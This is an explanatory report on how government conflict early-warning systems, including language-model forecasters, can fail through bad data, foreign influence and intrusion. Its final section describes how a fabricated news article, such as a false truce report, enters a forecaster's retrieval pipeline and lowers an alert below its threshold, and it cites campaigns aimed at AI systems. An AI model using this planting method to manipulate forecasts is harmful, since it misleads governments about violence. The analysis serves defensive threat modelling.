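# Threats to government AI early-warning systems, and defences against them

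## How government early-warning systems work and where they can fail

An early-warning system estimates the chance of a harmful event, such as a war, riot, flood, disease outbreak or the flight of thousands of people from their homes, early enough for a government to act. Its forecast is either a probability (a 15% chance of armed clashes in a given province next month) or an expected size (four attacks on civilians there). Officials set an alert threshold in advance, and a forecast above it triggers a required action, such as a message to an analyst or a payment from a relief fund.

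For most of their history, governments have relied on people reading cables and newspapers for early warning. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) found that people in the British and American intelligence services still did most of this work, with AI tools in a few special roles. According to The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict*, attempts to predict conflict by computer go back about two decades and long disappointed their makers, but advances in machine learning and large language models have brought many data scientists back to the problem.

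Any early-warning system will sometimes warn of an event that does not happen (a false alarm) and sometimes fail to warn of one that does (a missed warning). *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction* (Mittermaier and Gottwick, 2026) explains that designers can usually reduce one kind of mistake only by accepting more of the other. Somebody therefore has to decide which kind a government can better tolerate.

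### The systems and their users

Most conflict models learn from event data, which record the date, place and type of each protest, battle or attack. ACLED, a non-profit in Wisconsin, pays some 150 researchers around the world to maintain one of the largest event databases. It also runs a forecasting model on this data, the Conflict Alert System (CAST), which UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry use. CAST predicts the number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in every province in the world for each of the next six four-week periods, and ACLED publishes new predictions weekly. ACLED's *CAST methodology* lists the model's inputs: last month's violence in the province and its neighbours, the kinds of armed group active there, recent peace agreements, population, infant mortality and measures of the country's political institutions. The model is a large set of small decision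 trees built one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Because most provinces see no violence in most months, ACLED chose a training objective that suits data full of zeros. It then adjusts the predictions so that those for provinces add up to the country totals, and those for countries to the world total.

CAST also gives a high and a low scenario. To set them, ACLED reruns the model on past periods, records its errors for each place, and makes the range between them wide enough to have contained a chosen share of actual outcomes, such as 95%.

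The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS) works similarly but forecasts further ahead. Håvard Hegre leads it at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, and the UN Development Programme and the EU's diplomatic service have adopted it. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which uses VIEWS as its benchmark, reports that the system issues monthly forecasts for small grid squares across Africa and the Middle East up to 36 months ahead. The UN's International Organization for Migration forecasts displacement. In April 2026 it predicted that drought, floods and fighting would drive 304,362 people in Somalia from their homes within three months.

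By contrast, a language-model forecaster uses a large language model to search the news and estimate a probability. One of the strongest, from the company Cassi AI, starts by breaking the question into smaller ones and writing search queries for them. It then finds documents for the model to read, a step called retrieval, and discards those that are stale or irrelevant. Several models make forecasts from the remaining documents, and another model weighs their reasoning and produces a single probability. Such a system needs no training specific to conflict, so the same software can answer questions about coups and grain prices. Governments have begun to buy these forecasts. Mantic, a British startup that sells them, has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

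AI weather models differ from both because they use physical measurements as input. They learn from decades of past observations how the atmosphere changes over a few hours, then apply this repeatedly, starting from today's readings, to forecast the weather into next week. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run one alongside its conventional physics-based model since 2025. To mislead such a system, an attacker would have to tamper with measurements instead of news.

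Some systems mix these inputs. The University of the German Armed Forces in Munich is building a "prediction hub" for the German defence ministry that will include the analysis of images from satellites, drones and surveillance cameras, for instance to see how protesters gather, hold ground and disperse. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a paper by Anca Agachi, Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen and Molly Hickman for RAND, an American think-tank, describes a method in which experts write scenarios, break them into observable signals and turn the signals into precise questions, and a crowd of human forecasters estimates the probabilities. In May 2026 The Economist described an AI forecasting system of the same name, which RAND had finished in February. The AI system estimated a 20% chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year. RAND has since closed its crowd-forecasting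 programme.

### One warning, from the newspaper to the minister

Suppose two militias in a border province start fighting over a road. A local newspaper reports the clash and a resident posts a video. Both are open sources, meaning that anyone can obtain them. A researcher for an event database reads the report, checks it against the video and records one battle, with the date, the place and the names of the groups. Every later step in the warning system depends on this entry, and on someone having reported the fighting.

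At the end of the week, the model combines the new record with the rest of the province's history and produces a forecast, say a 0.15 probability of serious fighting next month. This exceeds the foreign ministry's threshold of 0.10, so an alert goes to an analyst. The analyst has other information, such as an embassy cable, a conversation with an aid worker, or perhaps classified intelligence that was not in the model's data. Balakrishnan and colleagues want analysts to treat model outputs as data points rather than finished intelligence. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) likewise treats forecasting as an addition to analysts' existing methods rather than a replacement. In the EU, the diplomatic service and the Commission's research centre first identify the countries at risk, then write a joint analysis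 of each conflict, on which officials base early action.

Many warnings fail at the last stage, when officials decide whether to act. *The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025) records a Commission workshop in March 2025 where participants described policy as mostly reactive even when warnings existed. They blamed a lack of money for early action and officials' resistance to deciding by algorithm. A survey of policymakers for the same event found that most regularly used quantitative data but few used AI tools. Respondents cited poor access to tools and data, lack of training, and doubts about data quality.

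*Machine Learning for Intelligence* (Voutaz, 2025), a review for the Swiss defence procurement office, describes intelligence work as a loop in which the decision-maker's response changes what the collectors look for next. If the minister asks for more on the border province, researchers will search harder there and will probably find more violence, and the next forecast will rise partly because of the extra searching.

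A language-model forecaster shortens this path a great deal, because retrieval brings in a newspaper article within minutes of publication and the model reads it directly. This speed is the system's great advantage in a fast crisis, but it means that no researcher checks the article first, and the researcher was the one person who might have telephoned the province to ask whether the fighting took place.

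### When a forecast is high enough to act on

The choice of 0.10 in the example was not arbitrary. Acting costs money whether or not the event comes. Call that cost *C*, and call *L* the loss that action avoids if the event does come. A government that waits loses *L* with probability *p*, which makes *pL* on average. Acting is the cheaper choice when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C* / *L*.

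If moving food and medicine to the province costs 2 million and avoids a loss of 20 million, the threshold for acting is 2/20, or 0.10. At a forecast probability of 0.15, the expected loss from waiting is 3 million, so the government should act. At 0.05, the expected loss is 1 million, so it should wait.

The effect of manipulating a forecast depends on whether the change crosses the threshold for action, as well as on its size. Lowering a forecast from 0.15 to 0.05 removes the warning, while an equally large reduction from 0.60 to 0.50 changes nothing because the government acts either way. An attacker therefore gains most where the unmanipulated forecast is near the threshold, since a small change is enough there. If 0.15 was the right figure, about fifteen out of a hundred provinces in this position would go on to see serious fighting with no supplies in place.

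The rule is a simplification. It assumes that the forecast is calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, and that lives and political embarrassment can be measured on the same scale as transport costs. The ratio is also often unclear. Schvitz and colleagues cite a study done with the International Monetary Fund in which a dollar spent on preventing conflict saves up to $103 later. If the upper figure is read as the loss avoided when a conflict does come, the threshold would be just under 1%. Few ministries have enough staff to respond to every alert at that threshold, so in practice it depends as much on staff time as on the ratio.

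### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Because wars, coups and massacres are rare, even a fairly accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a country has 200 districts, 4 of which will turn violent next month, and a system catches 75% of the violent districts but wrongly flags 10% of the peaceful ones. It correctly flags 3 districts and misses 1. It also wrongly flags about 20 of the 196 peaceful districts, so analysts receive about 23 alerts, of which 3 are true.

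The example's rate of 4 districts in 200, or 2%, is realistic. In the West African data that Mittermaier and Gottwick used, communal violence appeared in roughly 3% of observations, each covering a grid square of about 55 kilometres a side over three months. They therefore scored their models with a measure that leaves out peaceful squares the models did not flag. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because the system in the example is right about some 179 of 200 districts (90%), while a system that never issued a warning would be right about 196 (98%).

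Now let 20 more false alerts arrive, through bad data or by design. The costs are those of the border province, 2 million for each response and 20 million avoided for each true alert, with the government acting on everything:

| | Ordinary month | With 20 more false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 23 | 43 |
| True alerts | 3 | 3 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 13% | 7% |
| Cost of acting on all of them | 46 million | 86 million |
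| Loss avoided | 60 million | 60 million |
| Balance | +14 million | −26 million |

The extra alerts have pushed the share of true ones from above the 10% threshold to below it, so acting on alerts is no longer worthwhile, even though the system catches as many violent districts as before. An official who stopped responding at this point would be behaving sensibly, but would ignore all 3 true alerts along with the false ones.

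False alarms can cause missed warnings even when ministers still trust the system. If analysts have time to investigate 23 alerts a month and cannot tell true from false in advance, then out of 43 alerts they will reach, on average, fewer than 2 of the 3 true ones. Raising the alert threshold would reduce the number of alerts, but would also remove some true ones. Voutaz makes the same point about systems that detect cyberattacks, where false positives reduce the value of the whole system and expert time is the scarce resource. An adversary who wants a government to overlook one district may therefore succeed by triggering false alarms in twenty others.

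Leaders can also trust forecasts too much. Brookings' *Uncomfortable ground truths*, a paper on prediction in national security, raises concerns about senior leaders who rely on forecasts of human behaviour without understanding their limits. Such leaders are likely to act on a manipulated forecast without questioning it.

### How good the forecasts are

In April 2025 Balakrishnan and colleagues, writing for the Special Competitive Studies Project in Washington and the Alan Turing Institute's security centre in London, concluded that no AI system could reliably and consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints. They found that some models scored countries for instability years ahead, some forecast the outcome of an expected event such as an election weeks or months ahead, and some forecast where troop movements or attacks would occur, usually no more than a week ahead. None could predict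 when a war would start. The researchers argued that such events are rare, so there is little to learn from, whereas cyclones are an extension of ordinary storms, which meteorologists know a great deal about. They added that the trigger is often one person's decision, which is hard to foresee even with good classified intelligence.

Conflict models do well where fighting has already begun. CAST correctly predicted that the Brazilian state of Ceará, where criminal factions had been fighting, would see two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in July 2023. One correct forecast is little evidence of average accuracy, but it fits the general pattern that past violence is by far the strongest predictor in current models. When Mittermaier and Gottwick added data on climate and governance to a model that already had the history of violence, its performance did not noticeably change.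 Past violence cannot help predict conflict in a place that has had none. Corrado Scognamillo of the UN Development Programme's crisis-risk unit told The Economist that his team finds three public models useful, CAST and VIEWS among them, but only once conflict is under way. He called all models unreliable for new conflicts.

Language-model forecasters have improved quickly. Their accuracy is usually measured by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1), averaged over questions. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters (the people with the best forecasting records), the best score by a language model fell from 0.117 for a model released in October 2024 to 0.102 for one run a year later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap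 on Human Superforecasters* projected from this trend that language models would match superforecasters in November 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July of that year.

Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024, so improving machines were being compared with a fixed human result. The Institute had listed the same weakness among its own caveats. The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by running tournaments in which professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots' team trailed the professionals by 20.03 points a question. In spring 2026, the gap was 1.25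 over 99 shared questions. For the summer season, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported a gap of 0.26, far too small to tell from chance, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both humans and machines, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

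These results largely overturn the April 2025 finding for political questions in general, since a government can now buy forecasts as good as those of the best people. The case is much weaker for the outbreak of a new war. The tournaments ask about everything from carmakers' deliveries to elections, so a forecaster can have an excellent average score while getting the rare outbreaks wrong. In the country with 200 districts, a forecaster who answered 2% for every district every month would earn a Brier score of about 0.02 and never warn anyone. Matching the best humans also helps less on questions where those humans do poorly.

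Many of the questions ministries want answered are conditional, such as whether sending mediators would make fighting less likely. About a year before Astral Codex Ten published *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Specialists at the Institute expected steady improvement but still ranked AI systems below top superforecasters.

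### Who might interfere, and where

Security engineers begin with a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they can reach and what limits them. It saves defenders from having to prepare for everything. For example, a state planning an offensive might want its neighbour's forecast to stay below 0.10 for two more weeks. It might be able to publish articles and run social-media accounts but not enter the neighbour's network, and it would have to be careful, because discovery of its campaign would warn the neighbour. A criminal gang seeking a ransom has no interest in the forecast and only needs to stop the service. An intelligence agency may want the system to keep working so that it can spy on the analysts and see which countries worry them.

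Four risks run through all of this, and they enter the path from newspaper to minister at different points.

| Risk | Where it enters | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable sources | News reports and official figures, and the coding of them | False alarms and missed warnings that nobody intended |
| Foreign influence | Open sources, and sometimes the data from which a model learns | A false alarm or missed warning that serves the influencer |
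| Cyber intrusion | Any computer on the path, from the database to the alert channel | Altered forecasts, an outage or stolen data |
| Data leaks | Analysts' questions, stored records, published forecasts | An exposed secret |

Jack Rooney, who runs an intelligence firm in Dubai, told The Economist that disinformation campaigns are already spoiling social media as a predictor of unrest. A model cannot distinguish a foreign ministry's false posts from a teenager's. Forecasters have responded by looking for information that is harder to fake, which makes leaks more dangerous. The Soufan Centre, a New York non-profit that collects data for conflict forecasting, seeks undercover access to the group chats of organisations that advocate political violence. A leak of those records would endanger the people who supplied the access.

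A forecast can do harm even when the system works and nobody breaks in. Scognamillo worries that predictions of unrest, right or wrong, will tempt some regimes to crack down before anything has happened, and that they may draw unwelcome attention to newly vulnerable people. The migration agency published its Somalia forecast in less geographical detail than it had available.

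## Unreliable sources without an attacker

Suppose the local newspaper in the border province closed last year. The two militias fight over the road as before, but no reporter hears of it, so no researcher records a battle. The model's data show a quiet month, and its forecast is 0.06 instead of 0.15. The foreign ministry's threshold is 0.10, so no alert goes out. If serious fighting follows, the ministry will have had no warning, even though nobody lied to it or broke into its computers.

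All event data contains faults like this. They cause harm themselves and make attacks harder to spot, because a defender who sees a strange number must first rule out several innocent explanations.

### How a clash becomes a record

*LEMONADE* (2025), a paper that reuses ACLED's records for research on language software, describes how ACLED relies on people to compile and review them. Researchers gather reports in about 100 languages from news media, aid groups, security agencies, local partners and social media channels. They label each event with its type, the groups involved, the place and the casualties, and write a short English note that explains any doubts. Colleagues then review the records in three rounds.

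ACLED's quality team checked 1,265 randomly chosen events against the organisation's codebook. Five had the wrong event type and 32 lacked a party that the researcher should have named. Fewer than 1% of individual labels were wrong. The check covered only existing records, so it could not detect events that ACLED had missed.

The Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone (GDELT) uses software instead of researchers to scan the world's news, match phrases to a list of actions, and publish new events every 15 minutes. *CEHA* (2024), which introduces a dataset on the Horn of Africa, lists 563 million events in GDELT and 1.3 million in ACLED. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish university project that also codes by hand and supplies VIEWS with data, has 350,000. GDELT covers diplomacy and much else besides violence, so its total is not directly comparable with the other two.

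Software that matches phrases makes mistakes no researcher would make, and these produce false alarms. *The promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting* (Murphy, Sharpe and Huang, 2024) describes an American system, ICEWS, that logged 25 events between the United States and Iran in June 2019 as equal in severity to nuclear war. Most were only a war of words, without any fighting or threats. Another automated system, Phoenix, recorded a hippopotamus attack at Victoria Falls as a conflict between the United States and Zimbabwe. Northeastern University, whose political scientist David Lazer took part in a 2016 check of such systems, reports that only 21% of the protest records in GDELT referred to real protests.

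Automated systems also produce different results from one another. *Creating a Real-Time, Reproducible Event Dataset* (2016) compared the daily event totals of Phoenix and ICEWS from June 2014 to late 2015 and found a correlation of 0.49, excluding days with fewer than 1,000 events. The two systems therefore shared about a quarter of their day-to-day variation (0.49² ≈ 0.24). The paper still judged their statistical signals to be broadly similar.

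These results are about a decade old, and a current language model would be unlikely to mistake a hippopotamus for an army. But it would still record a false story as readily as a true one, and like earlier systems it can only code events that somebody has written down.

### Places where few reporters work

Afghanistan is one of the best tests of what the news leaves out, because the American military kept its own log of attacks. *The underreported death toll of wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2024) reviews two comparisons by the political scientist Nils Weidmann. In one, only 53% of events appeared in both UCDP's data and the military's. In the other, 28.5% of deadly insurgent attacks in 2008 reached the international news.

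Mobile phone coverage helps explain which attacks get reported. Weidmann (2015), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, took a military dataset containing almost all insurgent attacks, identified those that appeared in the international news, and found that attacks in areas with mobile coverage were more likely to appear. Mobile coverage appeared to increase violence in the news-based data, but the effect disappeared in the military's records. A forecasting model trained on the news would therefore learn to associate mobile coverage with violence, and its forecasts would be too high in areas with coverage and too low in areas without it.

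Evidence from Africa looks milder. *Communication Technology and Reports on Political Violence* examined violent events there from 2008 to 2010 and found that access to communications improved reporting only very slightly. The paper measured reporting by how precisely each record dated the event. This measure leaves out events that nobody reported, so the African result does not contradict the Afghan one.

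Conflict records appear to miss the largest share of deaths in minor clashes, which an early-warning system most needs to detect. Vesco and colleagues asked UCDP's own coders how many people had probably died, given the number on record. Their answers imply about two deaths on average where the record shows one, and about 130 where it shows 100. Above 23,000, they imply that the recorded figure is, if anything, slightly too high. These are experienced coders' estimates, not body counts.

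Preparations for violence may leave even less trace. Öberg (2025), in *Measurement Sophistry*, cites a comparison of troop movements in Darfur recorded by ACLED and by UN peacekeepers. No movement appeared in both sets of records. Öberg directs UCDP and was answering criticism from ACLED's founder, so he had a stake in the dispute, but two other researchers made the comparison.

Thin reporting tends to cause missed warnings, and it can also distort comparisons between parts of a country. The EU's asylum agency, EUAA, counted 1,024 security events in ACLED's data for Darfur between February and November 2024, three-quarters of them in North Darfur. The agency warned that the dangers of journalism in Sudan had caused significant under-reporting. An official reading those figures cannot tell how much of the gap arose because the other Darfur states were calmer and how much because they had fewer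 reporters.

### Late and revised records

Even a clash that somebody reports may reach the database too late. Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, downloaded ACLED's African data every Sunday from June 2024 to June 2025 and noted the week each event first appeared. On 30 June 2024 the database held 445 events for the week beginning 17 June, and by December it held 870 for that same week.

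More than half of events entered the database within two weeks, and about 84% within 20 weeks. Events with many deaths were added faster. Compared with events in closed autocracies, events still missing from the database in any given week were about a fifth more likely to be added that week if they had happened in democracies, and about a fifth less likely if they had happened in countries that hold elections under authoritarian rule.

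If a model such as CAST, which uses last month's violence, treats the latest week's records as complete, violence will appear to have fallen by half when nothing on the ground has changed, and the forecast will be too low. The usual result is a missed warning. Razakason and colleagues argue that late records bias forecasts, but they did not measure by how much.

Ordinary testing may hide this fault because the delay matters only in live use. Old records have had time to fill up, so a developer who tests a model on the complete records from 2023 will measure better accuracy than the ministry will get from the same model on current records.

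Epidemiologists had the same problem with infection counts during the Covid-19 pandemic and corrected for it by estimating how many reports were still to come, a technique called nowcasting. If a database normally holds 51% of a week's events at this stage, dividing a count of 445 by 0.51 gives roughly the right total. But the share varies from place to place. In Sudan most reports arrived in the first five weeks, while in Cameroon an event's chance of entering the database peaked at around week 13, so a single correction for Africa would be wrong for both countries.

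Late records can also arrive all at once. On 28 January 2025, ACLED added 3,901 events from South Sudan that were each more than 40 weeks old. A system that dated them by their arrival would falsely warn that a war had broken out that day. Dated correctly, they would change the province's recorded history, and the next forecast would probably rise because the record now showed more past conflict.

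### Changed rules

Murphy and colleagues report that ACLED counted 6,739 civilians killed by armed groups in Mexico in 2021, while UCDP counted 28. The gap comes mainly from ACLED including killings by unidentified armed groups, which UCDP leaves out. Mexican gangs often stay anonymous, so a model trained on UCDP's data would treat the country as nearly free of organised attacks on civilians.

ACLED's founder and colleagues argue that definitions must adapt as violence changes, or new kinds of it will go unseen. Öberg replies that nobody can measure a trend if the definitions keep changing. Both arguments have merit. An early-warning system with fixed definitions tends to miss warnings when violence takes a new form. Changing the definitions tends to cause false alarms, because the record jumps on the day of the change.

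ACLED has added gang violence in Ecuador from January 2022 onwards and has no plans to add earlier events. Some of the rise in Ecuador's figures that month therefore comes from the change in what ACLED records, not from a change in violence. New sources have the same effect. When a local network in Somalia began supplying ACLED with information in June 2025, the weekly number of recorded events rose by about half.

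Analysts who read ACLED's published list of these changes can allow for them, but a model that downloads the data every week will not unless somebody has built the list into it.

### Duplicate stories and machine-written news

Software that records events from news stories tends to find more conflict when there is more news. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014), a forecasting paper, reported that the number of events in GDELT grew exponentially, in step with the number of stories. Researchers usually correct for this by dividing event counts by the total for each month. This works for steady growth but fails when news outlets worldwide suddenly cover the same event.

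In 2014 the news site FiveThirtyEight used GDELT to chart a steep rise in kidnappings in Nigeria. Much of the rise came from worldwide coverage of a single crime, the abduction of schoolgirls from Chibok, which GDELT had recorded as hundreds of events. According to Murphy and colleagues, GDELT looks for repeats of a story only within 15 minutes of its first appearance, while newspapers update a big story for weeks. The site's map was also wrong, because GDELT places an event at the centre of the country when a report names no town. FiveThirtyEight apologised for the errors.

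Language models have made copying easier. A website funded by advertising can use a model to rewrite agency stories, and software that finds duplicates by comparing headlines or wording will miss the new versions. Any mistake the model makes then looks like new information. In December 2024 the BBC complained that Apple's automatic news summaries had told iPhone users, under the BBC's name, that a murder suspect had shot himself. The claim was false, but nobody had intended to deceive readers. Someone planting a false article could exploit the same weakness, but a site seeking advertising money has no interest in the forecast.

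Duplicates and invented events tend to cause false alarms. Murphy and colleagues expect machine-made data to contain more erroneous events as false text online increases, but they don't estimate how many.

### When a data programme loses its money

In early 2025 the American government froze much of its foreign aid, which had paid for many of the newsrooms and aid groups that report from war zones. That March, ACLED's founder, Clionadh Raleigh, estimated in its *The Raleigh Report* (2025) that the early effect was a fall of at least 5% in reported conflict events worldwide. She wrote that in extreme cases a shutdown could remove half of the usual information about a country.

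Losing a single partner can remove a large share of a dataset's events. A partner that had contributed about 20% of ACLED's events in Nigeria stopped in March 2025 because of the cuts. ACLED built local networks to replace it, but did not publish the records for the first seven months of the gap until March 2026. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, a source that provided about a quarter of ACLED's events went offline in November 2023, and ACLED is still looking for a replacement.

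The clearest case is Benin, where in June 2025 ACLED lost a partner that covered the northern departments and had contributed to about 65% of the country's recorded events. Three months earlier, ACLED had launched a report on jihadist groups expanding into the borderlands of Benin, Niger and Nigeria. If a northern department normally had ten recorded events a month and lost 65% of them, ACLED would now record three or four. Conflict models rely heavily on past violence, so the department's forecast would fall, as would CAST's forecasts for neighbouring provinces.

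Closures thus tend to cause missed warnings. Raleigh worried that people would take an absence of reports to mean that "no conflict occurred here". Having no forecast at all is safer in one respect, because a ministry can see that the forecast is missing and ask somebody else. Murphy and colleagues cite a team that could make no forecast for a third of African countries because there were too few observations.

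Warning systems for hunger and displacement have the same problem. Farming Portal's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* reports that the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which the American government funds, was offline from January to June 2025. Only one of its three regular assessment rounds that year fed into a later global estimate. The UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data found that the UN's refugee and migration agencies had cut their data staff by about 40% by early 2026. The migration agency expected to collect data in only four or five places in Somalia, after covering the whole country in 2024. With data from so few places, the agency will struggle to make its next displacement forecast for Somalia and to check whether the last one was right.

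### Grading the source and the report

Intelligence services have long assumed that some of their information is bad. Many, including those of NATO countries, grade reports on the Admiralty scale, which British naval intelligence devised around the time of the Second World War. An analyst gives each report a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the credibility of its contents.

| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the report |
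|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The two grades are separate because a source's record doesn't determine whether a particular report is true. A market rumour from an embassy driver with an excellent record might get a B4. A habitual liar's account might get an E2 if it fits everything else the analyst knows.

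People find it hard to keep the two grades separate. When US Army researchers examined ratings in the 1960s, most paired A with 1, B with 2 and so on, as though the raters were making a single judgement. In the 1970s another Army researcher asked officers to turn the grades into probabilities. Their answers varied widely, and the number influenced them more than the letter. More recently, the Canadian defence psychologist David Mandel and colleagues ran two experiments with about fifty professional analysts in all. The further apart the two grades were, the less the analysts agreed with one another and with their own earlier answers. The scale is therefore least dependable when the grades differ, as with the driver's rumour, even though such cases are the reason for having two grades.

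These studies are small, and they tested how people interpret grades more than whether the grades are right. Part of the problem is the scale's wording, which gives no figures for "usually" or "probably". The scale also has no place to record whether the "other sources" behind a grade of 1 are independent of the first.

### How much a second report is worth

Suppose a district has a 2% chance of serious fighting next month, and a reporter there writes that the militias are massing. If reporters write such a story in 80% of the cases where fighting is coming and in 10% of the cases where it is not, the story is eight times as likely when fighting is coming. The odds of fighting were 2 to 98, or about 0.0204. Multiplying by eight gives 0.163, which is a probability of 0.163/1.163, or 14%.

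A second reporter who checks independently multiplies the odds by eight again, and so does a third. If they just copied the first reporter, the odds stay the same, because they would have copied the story whether or not it was true.

| Reports | All independent | All copies of the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 57% | 14% |
| 3 | 91% | 14% |

Mistaking two copies of a report for two independent reports does not matter for a cheap response with a threshold of 10%, since one report is enough, but it does matter for an expensive response. If sending peacekeepers costs half of the loss it would avoid, the threshold is 50%. An official who makes this mistake will send them, although in 86 of 100 such cases no fighting would have followed.

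Intelligence officers use the term "circular reporting" for a single report that comes back through several channels and looks like confirmation. This can happen without any dishonesty. As Öberg explains, news organisations often relay what others with first-hand sources have reported, and local reporters sell their information to anyone who wants it. A single reporter's story may therefore appear in a national paper and on a foreign news agency's wire. If an embassy then writes a cable based on the paper, and an allied government sends a summary of the wire story, the analyst has four documents from four reputable organisations, all based on one reporter's account.

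Usually the analyst does not know who copied whom. Suppose there is an even chance that the second outlet repeats the first, and that otherwise it checks for itself. It will carry the story in 90% of cases where fighting is coming and in 55% where it is not. The second report therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.6, which raises the probability of fighting from 14% to 21%. If the second outlet always checked for itself, the probability would rise to 57%. Even a moderate suspicion of copying should remove most of the confidence that a second report seems to give.

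Circular reports mostly cause false alarms, though a mistaken denial can spread the same way and cause a missed warning. Language-model forecasters are exposed to both errors, because retrieval may return ten articles that all derive from one story. The system may count these as ten independent sources unless it traces them to their origin, which would be easier if the original story carried a verifiable signature.

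### Why nobody notices

A warning system that catches 75% of violent districts might fall to 50% because a few sources have closed. Telling those two rates apart with reasonable confidence takes about twenty violent cases. The country with 200 districts, 4 of them violent each month, would have twenty in five months. New wars are much rarer. A ministry that sees two a year in the region it watches would need ten years, and by then the sources, the rules and the model will all have changed.

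The missing records also distort the scoring. In the border province, the forecast was 0.06 and nobody recorded the fighting, so the official outcome is 0 and the squared error is 0.0036, an excellent score. If somebody had recorded the fighting, the error would have been 0.88. Losing reporters can therefore make a system look more accurate while it becomes less useful. Similarly, when an alert goes out and no violence appears in the data, the ministry cannot tell whether the warning was wrong or the violence went unreported.

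Human analysts depend on many of the same sources and have blind spots of their own, so these problems don't settle whether governments should use such systems. Murphy and colleagues point to Ethiopia, where the prime minister won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2019 and sent troops into Tigray in November 2020, which surprised most foreign governments. They argue that forecasting models can help identify unexpected conflicts, though they admit these are the hardest to predict. They cite an estimate that the chance of renewed conflict is 30% just after a conflict ends and 0.5% after ten years of peace.

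Balakrishnan and colleagues make a similar case for regions that intelligence services usually neglect. Few policymakers need a model to know that Denmark is likely to be more stable than Niger over the next two years. But when no analyst follows a country, the alternative to a flawed forecast is often no forecast at all, and a flawed one may at least prompt someone to contact the embassy.

The argument is persuasive for a country that has working newspapers but no desk officer in the ministry, and much weaker where reporters are as scarce as analysts. Since June 2025, a falling forecast for northern Benin may reflect only the loss of ACLED's partner there.

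## Planted news and language-model forecasters

A planted article is a fabricated news report published so that an early-warning system will find and use it. If a system uses news reports, a neighbouring state can plant articles to suppress its alerts without breaking into it. In the border province, where the forecast is 0.15 and the foreign ministry acts above 0.10, a false report that the two militias have agreed a truce might lower the forecast enough to prevent an alert.

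A fall in the forecast from 0.15 to 0.10, or in odds from about 0.176 to about 0.111, is enough to remove the alert. This happens if the system treats the truce report as 1.6 times as likely in a province that will stay quiet as in one about to see fighting. A genuine truce report would deserve at least that much weight, so the system's inference is sensible even though the report is false. The state behind the report only has to guess what the ministry is asking, which is easy for the government planning the offensive. It needs no password or knowledge of the ministry's model.

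Russian networks already publish fake news on a scale that would suit an attack on language-model forecasters. In June 2026 Bloomberg reviewed 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under sanctions. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation*, the documents describe "Project 2026", a network of fake think-tanks, media outlets and imitations of Wikipedia that aims to influence what search engines and AI systems treat as reliable, including future models trained on the same pages. The OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, reports thousands of such sites. Another Russian network, CopyCop, has used a language model to write for more than 300 fake news sites, according to the OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds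 of Fake News Sites* (2025). These accounts describe attempts to sway readers and chatbots and do not mention forecasting systems, but a forecaster that searches the open web may find the same pages.

Paid press-release services offer a simpler way to plant false news. Zhang and Stadie point out in *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) that anyone can publish through these services, and that commercial news searches cover them alongside the major publishers. In 2021, a fake release announced a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin, and Litecoin's price rose about 30% before Walmart denied the story.

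### From the question to the forecast

Most language-model forecasters work in much the same way. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, built theirs on a typical design:

1. Someone asks a question with a deadline, such as whether fighting in the province will kill at least 25 people by the end of next month.
2. The model writes several search queries, perhaps about the militias, the road and any peace talks.
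3. Retrieval returns the articles closest to those queries. A planted article enters here.
4. The model rates each article's relevance to the question, and the software drops those with low ratings.
5. The model reduces each remaining article to a list of points.
6. The model reads all the lists and makes several separate forecasts, each with its reasoning.
7. The software combines the forecasts into a single probability, usually their average or their median.

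The relevance rating does not guard against invented stories, because it measures only whether an article bears on the question. A story that a reporter invents to answer that question will score very well. The summary then removes the website's name and appearance, which might have made a human reader suspicious.

Combining several forecasts doesn't help much against planted news. Averaging works because random errors tend to cancel out, but it doesn't remove an error that all the forecasts share. If each forecast is 0.08 too low because every run read about the same false truce, the average is also 0.08 too low, however many runs there are.

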